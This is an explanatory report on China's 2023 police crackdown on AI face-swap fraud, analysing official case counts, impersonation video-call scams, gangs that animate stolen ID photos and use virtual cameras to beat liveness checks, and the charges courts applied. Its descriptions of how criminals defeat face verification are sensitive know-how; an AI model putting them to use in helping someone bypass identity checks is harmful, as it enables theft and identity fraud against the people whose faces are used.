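# China's 2023 police crackdown on AI face-swap fraud

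## What the ministry announced in August 2023 and what its figures count

On 10 August 2023 China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police authority, announced that police had solved 79 "AI face-swap" cases and arrested 515 people in a special campaign. The totals cover police forces across the country.

A face-swap (AI换脸) uses artificial intelligence to put one person's face on another's in a photo or video. Chinese police also use the term for animating a still photo with software so that the face blinks, nods or opens its mouth. In an impersonation call, criminals use a fake face or voice to convince the victim that they are a relative, friend or colleague, usually one who needs money. Other criminals never speak to a victim, but use the fake face to pass face verification, the check by which an app or a bank compares the face on camera with the identity on record. Part of that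 check, liveness detection, tests whether the camera is seeing a live person rather than a picture or a recording, which makes a photo that can blink valuable to criminals.

Face verification is an everyday nuisance in China. A Shanghai resident complained of scanning his face more than ten times a day for banking, shopping, make-up and gaming apps, according to *“一天下来被扫十几次”,如何防止人脸识别技术滥用?*, an article in the national legal newspaper 法治日报. The article also cites a February 2022 survey in which more than nine in ten respondents used face recognition at least occasionally in daily life or work.

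### A briefing about stolen personal data

The August briefing was about crimes involving personal information, namely the theft, sale and processing of private citizens' data. Face-swaps took up a small part of it. The main speaker was Sun Jinfeng, political commissar of the ministry's Bureau of Network Security Protection, which polices cybercrime. *Crimes involving stolen personal data increasing, ministry warns* (Yang, 2023) reports that Sun described a trade with a division of labour. Some people obtain the data by hacking, posing as customer service staff, bribing insiders or collecting it through mobile apps. Others resell it, process it or launder the proceeds. The buyers include telecom fraudsters, nuisance callers and people who post malicious comments for pay.

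Sun said that since 2020 police had solved 36,000 personal information violation cases and detained 64,000 suspects. They had also shut down more than 30 million illicit SIM cards and 300 million online accounts. More than 2,300 of the people arrested were insiders at telecom operators, hospitals, insurers, courier firms and similar businesses, according to Global Times' *Chinese police close 36,000 personal information violation cases in 3 yrs* (2023).

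The ministry runs this work through a yearly campaign against online crime called Clean Net (净网), which English-language state media also translate as "clean cyberspace". Sun said in Xinhua's *Chinese police arrest 515 suspects for deep-fake fraud* (2023) that each year's campaign since 2020 has concentrated on personal information. The face-swap operation seems to have been part of Clean Net. In *人工智能犯罪与我国对策研究*, a study of AI crime by Beijing police officers, 高, 孙 and colleagues (2025) credit the 79 cases to the campaign. The campaign continues, and Du reported on Clean Net 2026 that September in *China's MPS handles over 36,000 cyber-related cases so far this year* (2026). That figure matches the 36,000 of August 2023 only by coincidence, since it covers less than nine months and includes more than 11,000 cases about online rumours.

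Two of Sun's colleagues described the face-swap criminals' methods in a bilingual China Daily feature, which Hunan Today republished as *《孤注一掷》热映,这种新型诈骗逐渐猖獗……* (2023). Li Tong, deputy head of the bureau, said that criminals mainly used photos, especially identity-card photos, and combined them with names and ID numbers to get past face verification. Police and state laboratories had begun testing popular apps for this weakness. Huang Xiaosu, a technical director at the bureau, said that criminals add value to stolen data by cross-matching separate sets, such as identity records and shopping histories, to make a new one, or by using AI to turn a photo into the moving face that a verification system requires.

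Neither official was describing fake video calls in these remarks, although the headline of Xinhua's English report was about "deep-fake fraud", which most readers would take to mean such calls.

### When the count began

The sources don't agree on a starting date for the count of 79 cases. Xinhua, Global Times, and 高 and colleagues give none. The Chinese text of the bilingual feature says police solved the cases "in 2020" (2020年), but the English text says "since 2020".

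The count is unlikely to cover only 2020. If it did, the ministry would have been presenting three-year-old results as its answer to a current problem and omitting cases that fit Li's description exactly. In April 2021, for example, police in Hefei broke up a gang that animated strangers' photos so that customers could register phone cards. 新华视点's *多地现“变脸”诈骗案* (2022), an investigation by a Xinhua reporting team, places that operation within Clean Net 2021. The simplest explanation for the Chinese sentence is that an editor dropped 以来, the two characters that change "in 2020" to "since 2020".

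The campaign could also have started in 2022. A single mistyped digit would turn 2022年 into 2020年, and the same bureau used 2022 as a baseline a few months later, when Li Tong counted hacking cases from the start of that year in China Daily's *Chinese police step up fight against hackers, with thousands captured* (2023). Global Times mentions the campaign directly after an April 2023 fraud, in which a face-swap caller took 4.3 million yuan from a businessman in Fuzhou, and presents the campaign as a response to such crimes. That allows a third reading, in which the campaign was only a few months old.

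The published accounts do not settle the question. "Since 2020" is the most likely answer because it matches the baseline for the briefing's other totals, but it rests on one English sentence in a newspaper feature. The exact period for those other totals is also unclear. Xinhua gives the period for the 36,000 cases as "the past three years" and Global Times gives it as "nearly three years", but January 2020 to August 2023 is more than three and a half years.

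### Fewer than ten cases in June

After the Fuzhou case set off a run of stories about a coming wave of AI fraud, journalists asked the police whether it was real. Police judged talk of a nationwide outbreak of face- and voice-swap fraud to be false, according to Nanhai Today's *视频确认了 钱还是被骗了* (2023), a newspaper page of 14 June that drew on Xinhua's reporting. They put the number of such cases in the whole country at fewer than ten, much lower than the number given at the briefing two months later.

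An officer on the ministry's panel of experts said there were so few cases because each target takes so much work. To stage a convincing call, a fraudster has to collect personal details and many face images and voice recordings of the person to be imitated. The fraudster then has to steal that person's WeChat account and know enough about the victim to understand how the two are related. The officer said cases were still sporadic and had not broken out in many places at once, as happens with a mature type of fraud. Police added that the trend deserved close attention.

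There had been fewer than ten cases as of June, but by August police had solved 79. Either the crime rose sharply over the summer or the two figures count different things.

A sharp rise in cases looks unlikely. At least 70 new cases would have had to occur in the 57 days between the newspaper page and the briefing, and police would have had to solve all of them. Their own expert had also just said that the crime was too laborious to spread.

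The figures might differ partly because they cover different periods. Both could be right if the 79 cases go back to 2020 and the June figure of "fewer than ten" covered only that spring's incidents. Nanhai Today's article doesn't give a period for the June figure. If police meant all such frauds to date, that figure would already include the earlier years, so a longer period for the August figure would not explain the gap.

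More likely, the two figures count different crimes. The June figure covered fraud using a faked face and voice, which requires recordings and a hijacked account. The criminals Li Tong described needed an ID photo, a name and a number. Members of the Hefei gang charged only 2 to 10 yuan per video, and police found more than ten gigabytes of other people's face data on their computers. A business like that produces far more cases than one that spends weeks preparing a single call.

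Many of its cases would also be left out of a count of frauds. *AI 换脸行为刑法规制的纠偏*, a law article by 刘 and 姜 on how courts have punished face-swaps, describes defendants who used fake faces to get past identity checks. Depending on the facts, courts convicted them of infringing personal information together with fraud, of breaking into a government computer system, or of theft. 高 and colleagues also write about identity checks when they discuss the police effort against face-swap crime. They describe testing face recognition and liveness detection, and don't mention impersonation calls in that passage.

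Which part of the ministry was counting probably mattered too. The August figures came from the network security bureau, at a briefing about data theft. Totals for telecom and online fraud, the police category for fraud committed remotely by phone or internet, can come from a separate branch, the Criminal Investigation Bureau. Wang (2025) reported in *Crackdown on telecom fraud yields results* that an official from that bureau announced 1.74 million such cases for the five-year plan period that began in 2021. Nanhai Today does not name the bureau behind the June estimate, so it is a guess that the estimate came from a different bureau than the August figures, though that would fit well with a difference in definitions.

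Some of the 79 cases, however, were very probably impersonation calls. According to the Chinese version of the announcement, police launched the campaign because face-swaps were leading to members of the public being defrauded, and that wording fits an impersonation call at least as well as a fake registration. The Xinhua team's 2022 investigation already included such a call, in which a man in Wenzhou lost nearly 50,000 yuan to a fraudster who used a face-swap to pose as a friend.

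Still, most of them probably involved fake faces made to get past verification systems, or the supply of such faces, and the June figure probably left these out. No official has confirmed this. The ministry has since distinguished these crimes from impersonation fraud more clearly. In July 2026 Jiang Guoli, head of the Criminal Investigation Bureau, sorted AI-enabled crime into types. *公安部：多措并举应对“AI换脸”“深度伪造”等新型技术犯罪* (何, 2026) lists using forged identities to enter information systems and steal as one type, and posing as an acquaintance or authority figure to defraud as another.

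### The size of the numbers

The 515 arrests in 79 cases average about 6.5 people per case, which is high for this bureau. The personal-information total from the same briefing averages roughly 1.8 suspects per case, and the hacking figures Li Tong gave in November 2023 average about 2.9. The average face-swap case in this count evidently involved a group, which is consistent with suppliers, animators and account sellers working together. It does not prove that they did, because a few very large gangs could raise the average over only 79 cases, and impersonation fraud can also involve a group.

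Police solved 391,000 telecom and online fraud cases between January and November 2023, according to Xinhua's *China solves nearly 400,000 telecom, online fraud cases in 2023* (2024). The 79 face-swap cases equal about 0.02 percent of that total. The two figures cover different periods, and if the 79 cases go back to 2020, the true share was smaller still. Oddly, the ministry had announced exactly the same total for the same months of 2022, according to Yang's *Around 400,000 telecom, network fraud cases resolved* (2022). Using the 2022 total would therefore give the same share.

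A bigger problem with the percentage is that the two totals may define "case" differently. Police caught 79,000 suspects in the 2023 fraud campaigns, about one for every five cases solved, while the face-swap cases averaged more than six suspects each. Each defrauded victim probably counts as a separate fraud case, and one gang may be responsible for hundreds of them, while a face-swap "case" may be the investigation of an entire gang. If so, 0.02 percent understates how much harm face-swaps did. The fairer comparison is with the 36,000 personal-information cases, which came from the same bureau and perhaps the same years. The face-swap investigations account for about 0.2 percent of those cases and 0.8 percent of the suspects.

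Face-swap crime was rare among the cases that police solved, by both comparisons. But the comparisons are weak evidence of how much of it occurred, because a fake face that passes a bank's check leaves no obvious trace, and the person whose photo was used may never find out.

The Chinese verb translated as "arrested" in the announcement, 抓获, means that police caught the suspects. Formal arrest is a later step in Chinese criminal procedure and needs a prosecutor's approval. "Solved" is also a police term and does not imply a conviction. Press accounts of the briefing do not report how many of the 515 people prosecutors charged, with what offences, or how many the courts convicted. They also omit the number of victims, the amount of money lost in the 79 cases, and how the cases divide between impersonation calls and defeated face checks. That last breakdown would have resolved most of the confusion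 about the June figure.

Later announcements have not supplied the missing figures. At the July 2026 briefing, Jiang reported more than 170 cases of AI-generated rumours in half a year, but neither 何 nor Xinhua's *China intensifies fight against AI-enabled crimes* (2026) gives a count for face-swaps of either kind.

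## How the face-swap frauds worked

Impersonation calls and schemes to beat face checks rely on similar software but make money differently. A caller picks one victim and hopes for a large sum. Gangs that beat identity checks make fake faces in bulk, and many sell the resulting accounts for a few dozen yuan each.

### A seven-second call

Shandong police published one such case in the summer of 2023. According to Hunan Today, a young man in Jinan surnamed Feng was scrolling through Douyin, China's version of TikTok, when he received a message from what looked like a relative. The sender wanted a favour and asked Feng to add a new account on QQ, a messaging service. As soon as he did, he received a video call. It lasted seven seconds, long enough for Feng to recognise the face and the voice.

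The caller then blamed a bad connection and switched to text. Posing as Feng's relative, the caller claimed to have an urgent payment to make but no way to make it directly, and asked Feng to receive the money and forward it to a bank card. The caller sent two screenshots appearing to show successful transfers, but no money arrived. The caller said bank delays were normal and kept pressing Feng to advance the sum himself. Feng sent 300,000 yuan. When the caller asked for another 350,000, Feng got suspicious and phoned his real relative.

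Police traced the card to a purchase at a gold shop in Guangdong. They travelled to Dongguan the next day and caught three suspects, and later caught three more. The six had divided up the work of buying gold, making payments and dealing with people higher up. These jobs all involve moving money, and Hunan Today's account mentions nobody who made the fake face, so the six may have handled only the laundering.

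To pass as the victim's relative, the fraudster either steals the relative's account or opens a new one with a plausible excuse. The call is short because the victim may notice the fake face in a longer conversation. One way to fake a video chat is to play a clip prepared in advance, according to an AI security scientist interviewed in *为何AI诈骗成功率那么高？* (陈冰, 2023), and a clip can't answer questions. The false receipt makes the request look less like a loan, since the victim believes he is passing on somebody else's money.

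That last trick worked on Guo, the Fuzhou businessman whose case caused alarm in May 2023. A friend appeared to call him on WeChat and asked to pass a 4.3 million yuan bidding deposit through his company's account. The caller took Guo's bank details, claimed to have sent the money and sent a screenshot of the receipt. Guo paid the full sum in two transfers without checking whether anything had arrived, according to the English-learning site i21st. He said afterwards that the friend had never asked to borrow money, and that he had dropped his guard because he saw the face and heard the voice. Global Times' *Chinese netizens stay alert over AI scam* (2023) reports that, according to police, the fraud took ten minutes.

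Guo got most of the money back. Police and banks in Fuzhou and Baotou, a city in Inner Mongolia, intercepted 3,368,400 yuan, or 78 percent. Police were still trying to recover the other 931,600 yuan, which had already been transferred, when China Daily's *Police warn of AI fraud after man duped by 'friend'* (2023) appeared. Baotou police publicised the Fuzhou fraud because they had intercepted money at a local bank at Fuzhou's request, according to Yicai Global's *China Uncovers Country's Largest AI Face-Swap Scam for Nearly USD610,000* (2023). Within two days of their statement, a Weibo hashtag about AI scams "exploding across the country" had more than 120 million views, according to Reuters' *‘Deepfake’ scam uncovered in China* (2023).

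Other callers pose as the boss. Another Fuzhou employee and several colleagues lost 48,000 yuan to a fake employer, Sixth Tone reported in its coverage of the Guo case. *AI诈骗形式多样* (2025), a feature in Zhejiang's legal newspaper, describes a department manager in Yinchuan who sent 200,000 yuan within about 15 minutes of a video call from his "boss". He discovered the fraud only when he reported to his real boss that afternoon. In Changzhou, a fraudster posing as a classmate sent voice messages to a victim surnamed Liu, then made a video call and "borrowed" 6,000 yuan.

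### What a call costs the caller

The Changzhou case is hard to reconcile with the police expert's argument in June 2023 that such calls took too much work to spread. Gathering everything on his list, from voice recordings to a stolen WeChat account, might be worth the effort for 4.3 million yuan, or for 300,000, but it is hard to see how it could be for the 6,000 yuan involved in Changzhou.

The software accounts for little of the expense. Sellers that month were mostly asking 2,000 to 3,000 yuan for a face-swap package and another 500 for a custom face, according to Qilu Evening News' *“AI换脸诈骗潮”来了？* (2023). One successful fraud the size of the Changzhou case would cover that. Footage of the face to be copied can be free. 新华视点 found that the fraudster in the 2022 Wenzhou case took the friend's face from videos the friend had posted on social media. The larger expense is the labour of choosing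 a victim, learning who they trust and getting hold of a believable account.

Even there, the expert's list looks too strict. The Jinan gang used a new QQ account for the call, and seven seconds of video needs very little speech. A gang willing to fail more often could do each item less thoroughly. But live impersonation still took a lot of work two years later. Wu Kegang, head of the police anti-fraud centre in Ningxia, said in the 2025 feature that criminals could now swap faces in real time during a call, but had to train the software on many photos taken from different angles.

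The low-cost cases may also have involved less AI than the headlines suggested. In Nanhai Today, the same expert warned that press reports had described typical details of some cases inaccurately, though he didn't say which. The newspaper also describes an older trick that requires no synthetic voice, in which a thief takes over a WeChat account, forwards the owner's old voice messages to friends and asks them for a loan. Its short account of the Changzhou fraud includes Liu's belief that he had seen the real classmate, but no evidence of how the face was faked.

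Reports of the Guo case differ on details. Yicai Global says the friend asked to borrow the money, which Guo specifically denied. China Daily dates the call to 20 April, a Thursday, while Global Times puts it on a Friday. In the 2025 feature, a police officer in Guizhou describes a Mr Guo, head of a technology company, whose friend asks by video to pass a bidding deposit through the company account. This is evidently the Fuzhou case from two years earlier, with the place name omitted. Readers who see several versions could easily count the case more than once.

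### From an identity photo to a working account

In the other scheme, fraudsters start by buying stolen personal data. One gang paid 5 to 10 yuan on an overseas chat service for a record with a name, an ID number and an ID photo, according to Xinhua's *揭秘“AI换脸”诈骗黑色产业链* (2026). Dealers also sell fuller sets, which they call "material" (料), containing images of both sides of the identity card, a picture of the owner holding it and a selfie. 新华视点 found that these sets had been traded many times without the owners' knowledge.

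Some of this data comes from face checks. A proper check compares only measurements of the face, such as the distance between the eyes. A security specialist told Xinhua that disreputable companies instead keep the whole photo, including the background. Some apps also show a fake verification screen and record the user nodding and blinking. A technician explained in CCTV News' *大学生用“AI人脸伪造视频”盗刷5万余元* (2026) that this footage is more convincing than anything AI generates from a photo, because it shows the real person.

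Criminals who have only a photo of the victim use software to make the face move, then trick the app into accepting the result as live camera footage. The name and ID number match a real identity record, and so does the face, because the photo shows the same person. A leaked face remains useful to criminals for years because the victim can't change it like a password.

Many gangs use the fake face to open new accounts, while others use it to get into existing ones. China National Radio's *能点头会眨眼却不是真人* (2026) reports that two men in a case published by a Hangzhou court got into strangers' shopping accounts and sold the delivery addresses and shopping cart contents. They also passed identity checks for paying customers. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 806*, another Hangzhou group sold the personal data it collected this way to fraud syndicates. The trade therefore partly sustains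 itself, because gangs use stolen records to get into accounts and then take newer records from them.

A case from Rugao, in Jiangsu, connects the two schemes. In 2020 and 2021, three men made moving faces to unblock WeChat accounts that others had stolen and WeChat had then suspended. Only the registered owner could apply to lift a suspension, so the thieves needed the owner's face. The three men earned about 52,000 yuan in total, according to figures in Yangtse Evening Post's *AI变脸“复活”被封微信号？* (2026). Their customers included marketers and people doing illegal business. An impersonation caller needs a stolen account in good standing, but the newspaper doesn't say that anyone used a restored account for such a call.

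### Why fake faces scale better than fake calls

Faking a face for an identity check doesn't require the research that a scam call does. A failed attempt wastes a few minutes, whereas a failed call can waste all the preparation and alert the victim. The work also takes little skill. Many of the eight suspects in the 2021 Hefei case had no steady job, some had not finished high school, and they had taught themselves in a few months from tutorials bought online. Their customers ordered videos by the hundred or the thousand.

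By 2026 police were describing much larger operations. The largest in these reports, first reported that March, was in Jiaozhou, a city administered by Qingdao. Police caught 14 suspects, most around 20 years old, and seized more than 50,000 moving-face videos. According to Xinhua, the gang had sold over 80,000 social media and short-video accounts, many for 30 to 50 yuan each. Buyers used them to advertise overseas gambling and pornography sites, because platforms give verified accounts more freedom to post.

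A local court has since jailed eight people in what is evidently the same case. According to Litchi News' *8人用AI伪造人脸识别视频获刑* (2026), suspects said that each video took ten-odd minutes to make, that they made at most 30 or 40 a day, and that 50 to 60 percent got through. They said they mainly served dating platforms.

These numbers don't fit together. If each of the 50,000 videos had been used once, a pass rate of 50 to 60 percent would give 25,000 to 30,000 accounts, far short of 80,000. Perhaps the gang used the same video on several platforms, or had deleted many videos before the police arrived. Xinhua's figure for the illegal gains, just over 600,000 yuan, is more puzzling because it works out to about 7.5 yuan per account, a fraction of the quoted price. If the figure is net profit, the cost of buying records would explain some of the gap, and resellers may have taken much of the rest.

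Either way, the earnings were modest for the volume. The whole Jiaozhou business made less than the 931,600 yuan that the fraudsters got away with in Guo's ten-minute call. Fake verification can abuse more identities than a scam call, but it doesn't necessarily make more money.

A Nanjing case suggests that theft from existing accounts is harder still. The defendant, surnamed Fu, bought more than 1.95 million personal records. He used face-swap software to enter the payment accounts of 23 people and changed the password and linked phone number on five of them. He then used one person's bank card to buy two phones for 15,996 yuan. A court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison in October 2024, according to AI Incident Database's *Can “AI face-changing” bypass facial recognition defenses?* (2025), which carries a translated CCTV report. The report does not include how many of the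 records Fu tried, so his success rate is unknown, but he attacked several payment platforms and got into only one. A prosecutor explained that this platform let users change a password after a face scan alone, and that one more identity check would have stopped him.

An extra check, such as a verification code, helps, but criminals can get past it too. In Changsha, a university student surnamed Wu sold fake faces to fraud gangs in 2026 or shortly before. The gangs posed as customer service staff or game streamers and talked victims into installing software that gave away their personal information. Wu received the verification codes along with the photos, which let him reset payment passwords, and a laundering crew emptied the linked bank accounts. According to CCTV News, three victims lost a little over 50,000 yuan in just under four months. Because the gangs had to deceive each victim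 to get the code, the scheme had lost most of its advantage over a phone scam.

### How well the checks hold up

*Seeing is Living?*, a 2022 USENIX Security paper by Li, Wang and colleagues, showed the weakness of liveness detection a year before the ministry's briefing. The researchers built an automated system to test, with deepfakes, the face verification services that leading cloud companies rent out to app developers. They found that most of the services had no deepfake detection. The rest had erratic detection, which could catch a high-quality fake while missing a poor one. The researchers then adapted the attack to what they had learned and raised its success rate by up to 70 percent.

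The researchers also tried the attack on several apps that relied on these services, and concluded that many such apps were vulnerable. A flaw in a service matters more than a flaw in any one app, because the apps that use the service inherit it. The vendors confirmed the findings, but the study covers products from 2022, and both vendors and attackers have changed their methods since.

An employee of a large bank told China National Radio that its remote checks now examine image noise, lighting, skin texture and depth as well as movement. An AI security practitioner in the CCTV report on the Nanjing case said that the industry's best technology detects over 95 percent of fakes. The Jiaozhou gang's 50 to 60 percent pass rate is a suspect's estimate for mostly low-stakes platforms, so both figures could be true, though neither comes from a controlled test.

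The difference between these rates would determine whether the business is profitable. At the Jiaozhou rate, a gang needs about two videos per account. If a platform caught 95 percent, the gang would need about 20, which would take more than three hours at the suspects' pace, for an account that sells for 20 to 50 yuan. A bank account with savings in it might still be worth the effort.

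## How police and courts pursued the cases

Police arrested people all along the trade, from data sellers to money launderers. They also tested popular apps for weaknesses and warned the public about fake video calls. Courts then classified the defendants' conduct as several different crimes.

### Following the data and the money

Whom the police caught depended largely on where their investigation started. The Jiaozhou case began in July 2025, when officers patrolling the internet found a person surnamed Jia selling identity photos, everyday snapshots and names, according to Litchi News. Police traced payments and data through the rest of the chain and made arrests in four provinces. Xinhua reports that they seized more than 80 phones and computers, along with 60 cloud servers on which the gang ran simulated phones to register accounts. The gang's software all ran on foreign servers and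 most payments were in virtual currency, which made the investigation harder.

The court's judgment covers only eight of the 14 suspects, and news reports don't explain why. The other six may face separate trials, or prosecutors may have dropped their cases.

Police in the Jinan case traced the victim's money, which led them to people who had handled it. According to Hunan Today, they investigated the suspects for assisting online crime (帮信罪). This offence covers people who knowingly provide payment services, technical support or similar help for somebody else's internet crime. It carries at most three years in prison, whereas the most serious frauds can bring a life sentence. A person arrested in a face-swap case may therefore have had no part in making the fake. The ministry has never said how many of its 515 suspects were involved in making fakes.

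Police can probably find makers of fake faces more easily through the data trade than through a victim's bank transfer, because the makers have to advertise. The three men in the Rugao case found their customers by posting in QQ groups.

### Testing the apps and warning the public

The network security bureau and state laboratories tested face recognition and liveness detection in apps that had many users and conspicuous problems. Hunan Today lists messaging, live-streaming, social networking, shopping and payment apps, and 高 and colleagues add gaming platforms. When the testers found a weakness, police told the operator to upgrade its safeguards and its recognition algorithm.

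Of everything police did, the laboratory testing of payment apps had the best chance of a lasting effect, because a repaired app resists all gangs, including new ones that replace those police have arrested. The published accounts leave out which apps the laboratories tested, how many failed, and whether the operators fixed them.

Later cases suggest that many weaknesses remained. In early 2020 a group in Henan used a "virtual camera", a program that replaces the live picture with a prepared video, to get past the face check in the traffic police's app. Years later, the Jiaozhou gang used the same kind of tool to register accounts on what Xinhua calls mainstream social and short-video platforms. The two men in the Hangzhou shopping-account case also installed one, according to China National Radio. The reports don't name the platforms, so the laboratories may never have tested them, but police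 said the tests covered these types of app.

The public warnings dealt mainly with impersonation calls. Hunan Today advised readers to confirm a caller's identity through a second channel and to choose bank transfers that take 24 hours to arrive. It advised older people to hang up and call their family back. This advice is sensible, and the Jinan fraud collapsed once the victim phoned his real relative. But it can't help people whose identity photos a gang is using to open accounts, because they never get a call. The feature also told readers to guard their personal data, which is too late for anyone whose photo has already leaked.

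### Similar conduct, different charges

China has no separate offence of making a face-swap, so prosecutors have to charge it under older offences. 刘 and 姜, criminal law scholars at China University of Political Science and Law, compare three identity-check cases that show how much the results can vary.

In 2018 a group bought strangers' personal data and turned photos of those people into three-dimensional heads that passed the face check on Alipay, a payment app. Alipay paid at least 28 yuan for each new user recruited, and the group registered more than 1,700 accounts, which would have earned it at least 47,600 yuan. A court in Quzhou, Zhejiang, convicted the defendants of fraud and of infringing citizens' personal information, and punished them for both crimes.

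The Henan group processed traffic violations for a fee. Drivers in China lose licence points for violations. Between February and April 2020, the group registered strangers on the traffic police app and used their points to cover violations by drivers elsewhere. The court convicted the group only of illegal intrusion into a computer system, under a form of the offence that protects systems used for state affairs, national defence and advanced science.

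In another case, the defendant bought personal data, made fake faces from the identity photos and emptied the victims' payment accounts. The court convicted the defendant only of theft, although the Quzhou court had added a conviction for the personal data in its case.

Some of the variation is reasonable, because the Quzhou group deceived a company into paying rewards, while the account thief took individuals' money. But the offenders in all three cases misused strangers' identities, and courts punished that as a separate crime only in the Quzhou case.

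刘 and 姜 think the Henan judgment was wrong. They argue that a "state affairs" system has to matter to national security, and an app for traffic fines does not. In their view, the defendants also did not break into anything, because they opened the app in the ordinary way and gave it false information. If that counted as intrusion, they argue, so would using a friend's campus card to get through a gate. They think the court should have convicted the group of infringing personal information instead.

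### Convictions for making the fake face

The three judgments concern people who used fake faces in their own schemes. Many gangs only sell the fakes, and courts have come to treat these sellers fairly consistently.

In July 2022 the Rugao court convicted all three men in the WeChat case of infringing personal information. According to Yangtse Evening Post, the court reasoned that a face identifies a person, so a photo of a face is personal information, and so is an animated video made from it. The men obtained personal information illegally when they bought or accepted the photos, and provided it illegally when they sold the videos or used them to unblock accounts. The offence requires "serious circumstances", and illegal earnings of 5,000 yuan are enough to meet that requirement. Each man had earned between roughly 14,800 and 19,700 yuan.

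The three sentences ranged from eight to eleven months, and two were suspended after all the defendants had confessed and handed over their earnings. The judgment is now in the People's Courts case database. The Supreme People's Court reviews the database's reference cases before other judges use them, so the judgment should have some influence beyond Rugao.

The top court had already publicised a similar conviction on 12 June 2025. From June 2021, a man surnamed Xu bought facial images of around 130 people and software for bypassing face checks, and used them to unblock gaming accounts. He also rented out the software and resold the data (Cao, 2025, *Personal data breach made criminal offense*). Another man, surnamed Li, used Xu's software to restore blocked social media accounts. Xu got nine months in prison and Li got six, both for infringing personal information.

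Xu made only 6,000 yuan, not far above the earnings threshold the Rugao court applied, but he got a longer sentence than Li, who made 30,000 yuan. Cao doesn't explain why, though supplying the software may have counted against Xu.

China Justice Observer's *SPC Releases Typical Cases on AI Voice, Face-Swapping & Cyberbullying* (2025) lists the conviction among six model cases about violations of personal rights. In another, a software company used a person's portrait in a face-swap app without permission. The technology was much the same, but the case was civil, and the company was held liable for infringing portrait rights.

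A civil court also ruled against two men who beat identity checks in the Hangzhou shopping-account case. It held at first instance that they had violated the personal information rights of many unspecified people and harmed the public interest. A judge's assistant told China National Radio that courts should look beyond each victim's loss in such cases, because breaking an identity check can lead to a series of further harms.

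### The argument over a new offence

Some Chinese scholars want China to create a crime of identity theft, as the United States did in a 1998 law. 刘 and 姜 describe two arguments for it. The first is that existing offences leave a gap. For example, it may not be illegal for a criminal to copy a photo that somebody has posted publicly. The second is that the law covers both the theft of data and the final fraud, but punishes the step between them, the use of a false identity, too lightly.

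刘 and 姜 argue that people who post a selfie have not agreed to its use in crime, so collecting it for that purpose is already illegal. They also object to light punishment, which they blame on a doctrine that Chinese courts apply when one crime serves as the means to another. A judge applying it may treat buying the data and faking the face as steps towards a theft, and punish only the theft. 刘 and 姜 would drop the doctrine and count each act separately, so the man who emptied payment accounts would be punished for the stolen data as well as the stolen money. Where a single act breaks several laws, they would still punish only the most serious offence, but the court would name the others in its judgment.

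The best argument against creating a new offence is that it would not solve the problem by itself. If judges kept treating the fake identity as a step towards theft, they would convict only of theft, as they do now. Legislators would have to change how courts count crimes anyway, and the existing offences would then be enough.

This works well for thieves and fraudsters, but less well for a small supplier of fake faces. At the Hefei gang's top price of 10 yuan per video, a maker would have to sell 500 videos to earn 5,000 yuan. The law has other tests of seriousness besides earnings, but an offence built around personal data is still an awkward measure of the harm a fake identity can do, since a money launderer might open a bank account with a single video.

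The sentences give some support to the complaint about the middle of the chain. Xu's nine months looks light beside the three years and one month another defendant received for getting into 193 home cameras, in a case the top court publicised the same day. The Nanjing man who used fake faces to enter payment accounts got four and a half years. But infringing personal information can bring up to seven years in especially serious cases, so courts could punish large suppliers much more heavily under existing law. The short sentences may only reflect how little these defendants earned.

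Police officers are among those who want more legislation. 高 and colleagues propose new judicial interpretations, changes to the elements of existing crimes and, where those fall short, new offences. They complain that prosecutors still have to use provisions on defamation, fraud, assisting online crime and similar matters against AI-made rumours. These provisions are scattered, but they do allow prosecutors to bring charges.

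The Supreme People's Court has so far relied on existing offences. In September 2026 it issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, which CCTV News' *最高法发文明确“AI换脸拟声”等案件裁判规则* (2026) summarises. Most concern civil liability. For example, using someone's likeness without consent to generate and publish a recognisable digital figure infringes that person's rights. The guidance gives only general principles on crimes committed with AI.

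### Did the campaign check AI crime?

After citing the campaign's totals, 高 and colleagues conclude that police "effectively checked" the momentum of AI-related crime. Yet earlier in the same article, they list rapid growth in the number of cases as the first trend in AI crime and say that the cases police see have increased year after year since 2015.

Both statements could be true if the crime would have grown even faster without the campaign. To show that, the officers would need figures for face-swap crime before and after the campaign, and they give none. Arrest counts measure police activity, and they would rise whether the campaign was working or the crime was getting worse.

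According to the title of a January 2024 ministry release cited in the article's footnotes, telecom and online fraud cases had fallen continuously since August 2023. The timing fits the crackdown, but the release covers all remote fraud, and face-swaps were too rare to noticeably change that total. The article also credits police cooperation with Myanmar for breaking up fraud rings that used AI, which could also explain a fall.

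The evidence for rapid growth isn't strong either. The officers rely on a report by the cybersecurity company Qi An Xin that deepfake fraud rose by 3,000 percent in 2023. A security company has an interest in alarming numbers, and an increase that large usually means the starting figure was tiny. The officers' statement about police experience since 2015 is stronger evidence, but they don't publish the annual counts behind it.

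More recent totals have the same limitation. Telecom and online fraud fell year on year for eight consecutive months from October 2025, according to Yang (2026), in *Telecom, online fraud cases continue to fall, but vigilance urged*, but face-swap fraud could have risen over those months without showing up in the total. The Jiaozhou gang had sold more than 80,000 accounts by the time police caught it, at least about two years after the ministry's announcement. One gang can't establish a national trend, but its sales are hard to reconcile with the idea that police had curbed this kind of crime. The officers' claim may be right about impersonation calls, but their article doesn't demonstrate it, and nobody has published usable data on how the number of those calls has changed over time.

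### Policing in 2026

At the briefing on 24 July 2026, Jiang Guoli of the Criminal Investigation Bureau described a system that relies more on spotting fraud in progress. Police have built models to detect warning signs. 何 lists these as frequent video calls from strangers, silent calls that record the person who answers, repeated retrieval of face material within a short time, and video requests from abroad. The ministry sends the resulting alerts to local police, who try to talk the potential victim out of paying.

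The models should work best against gangs that call many people. They would have worked less well against the Fuzhou fraud, in which the call appeared to come from a friend on WeChat, or the single seven-second call in Jinan. The sign involving face material might also help catch gangs that attack identity checks, though Jiang presented it as a sign of fraud.

The national anti-fraud app now includes a tool that checks uploaded videos, voice recordings and pictures for traces of AI. But someone who receives a brief live call has nothing to upload unless they recorded it, and anyone suspicious enough to record a call could ring the real person instead. The tool seems more useful for forwarded clips and voice messages.

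Police also inspected AI services more than 600 times in the first half of 2026 and took enforcement action against providers more than 30 times, through warnings, orders to fix problems and shutdowns. The ministry didn't say what the providers had done wrong or whether any of them offered face-swap tools. It is also designing a security review for AI services and safety standards for synthetic images, and is working on labelling and a cybercrime law.

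Jiang said police were pursuing groups that supply the technology for these crimes, which continues the approach of 2023, but he did not say how many. The only cases he counted involved AI-made rumours, which led to penalties for more than 190 people. Neither CCTV News' *公安部：上半年共侦办利用AI工具生成网络谣言案件170余起* (2026) nor Beijing News' *如何应对“AI换脸”“深度伪造”等新型技术犯罪？公安部回应* (2026) gives a figure for face-swap fraud.

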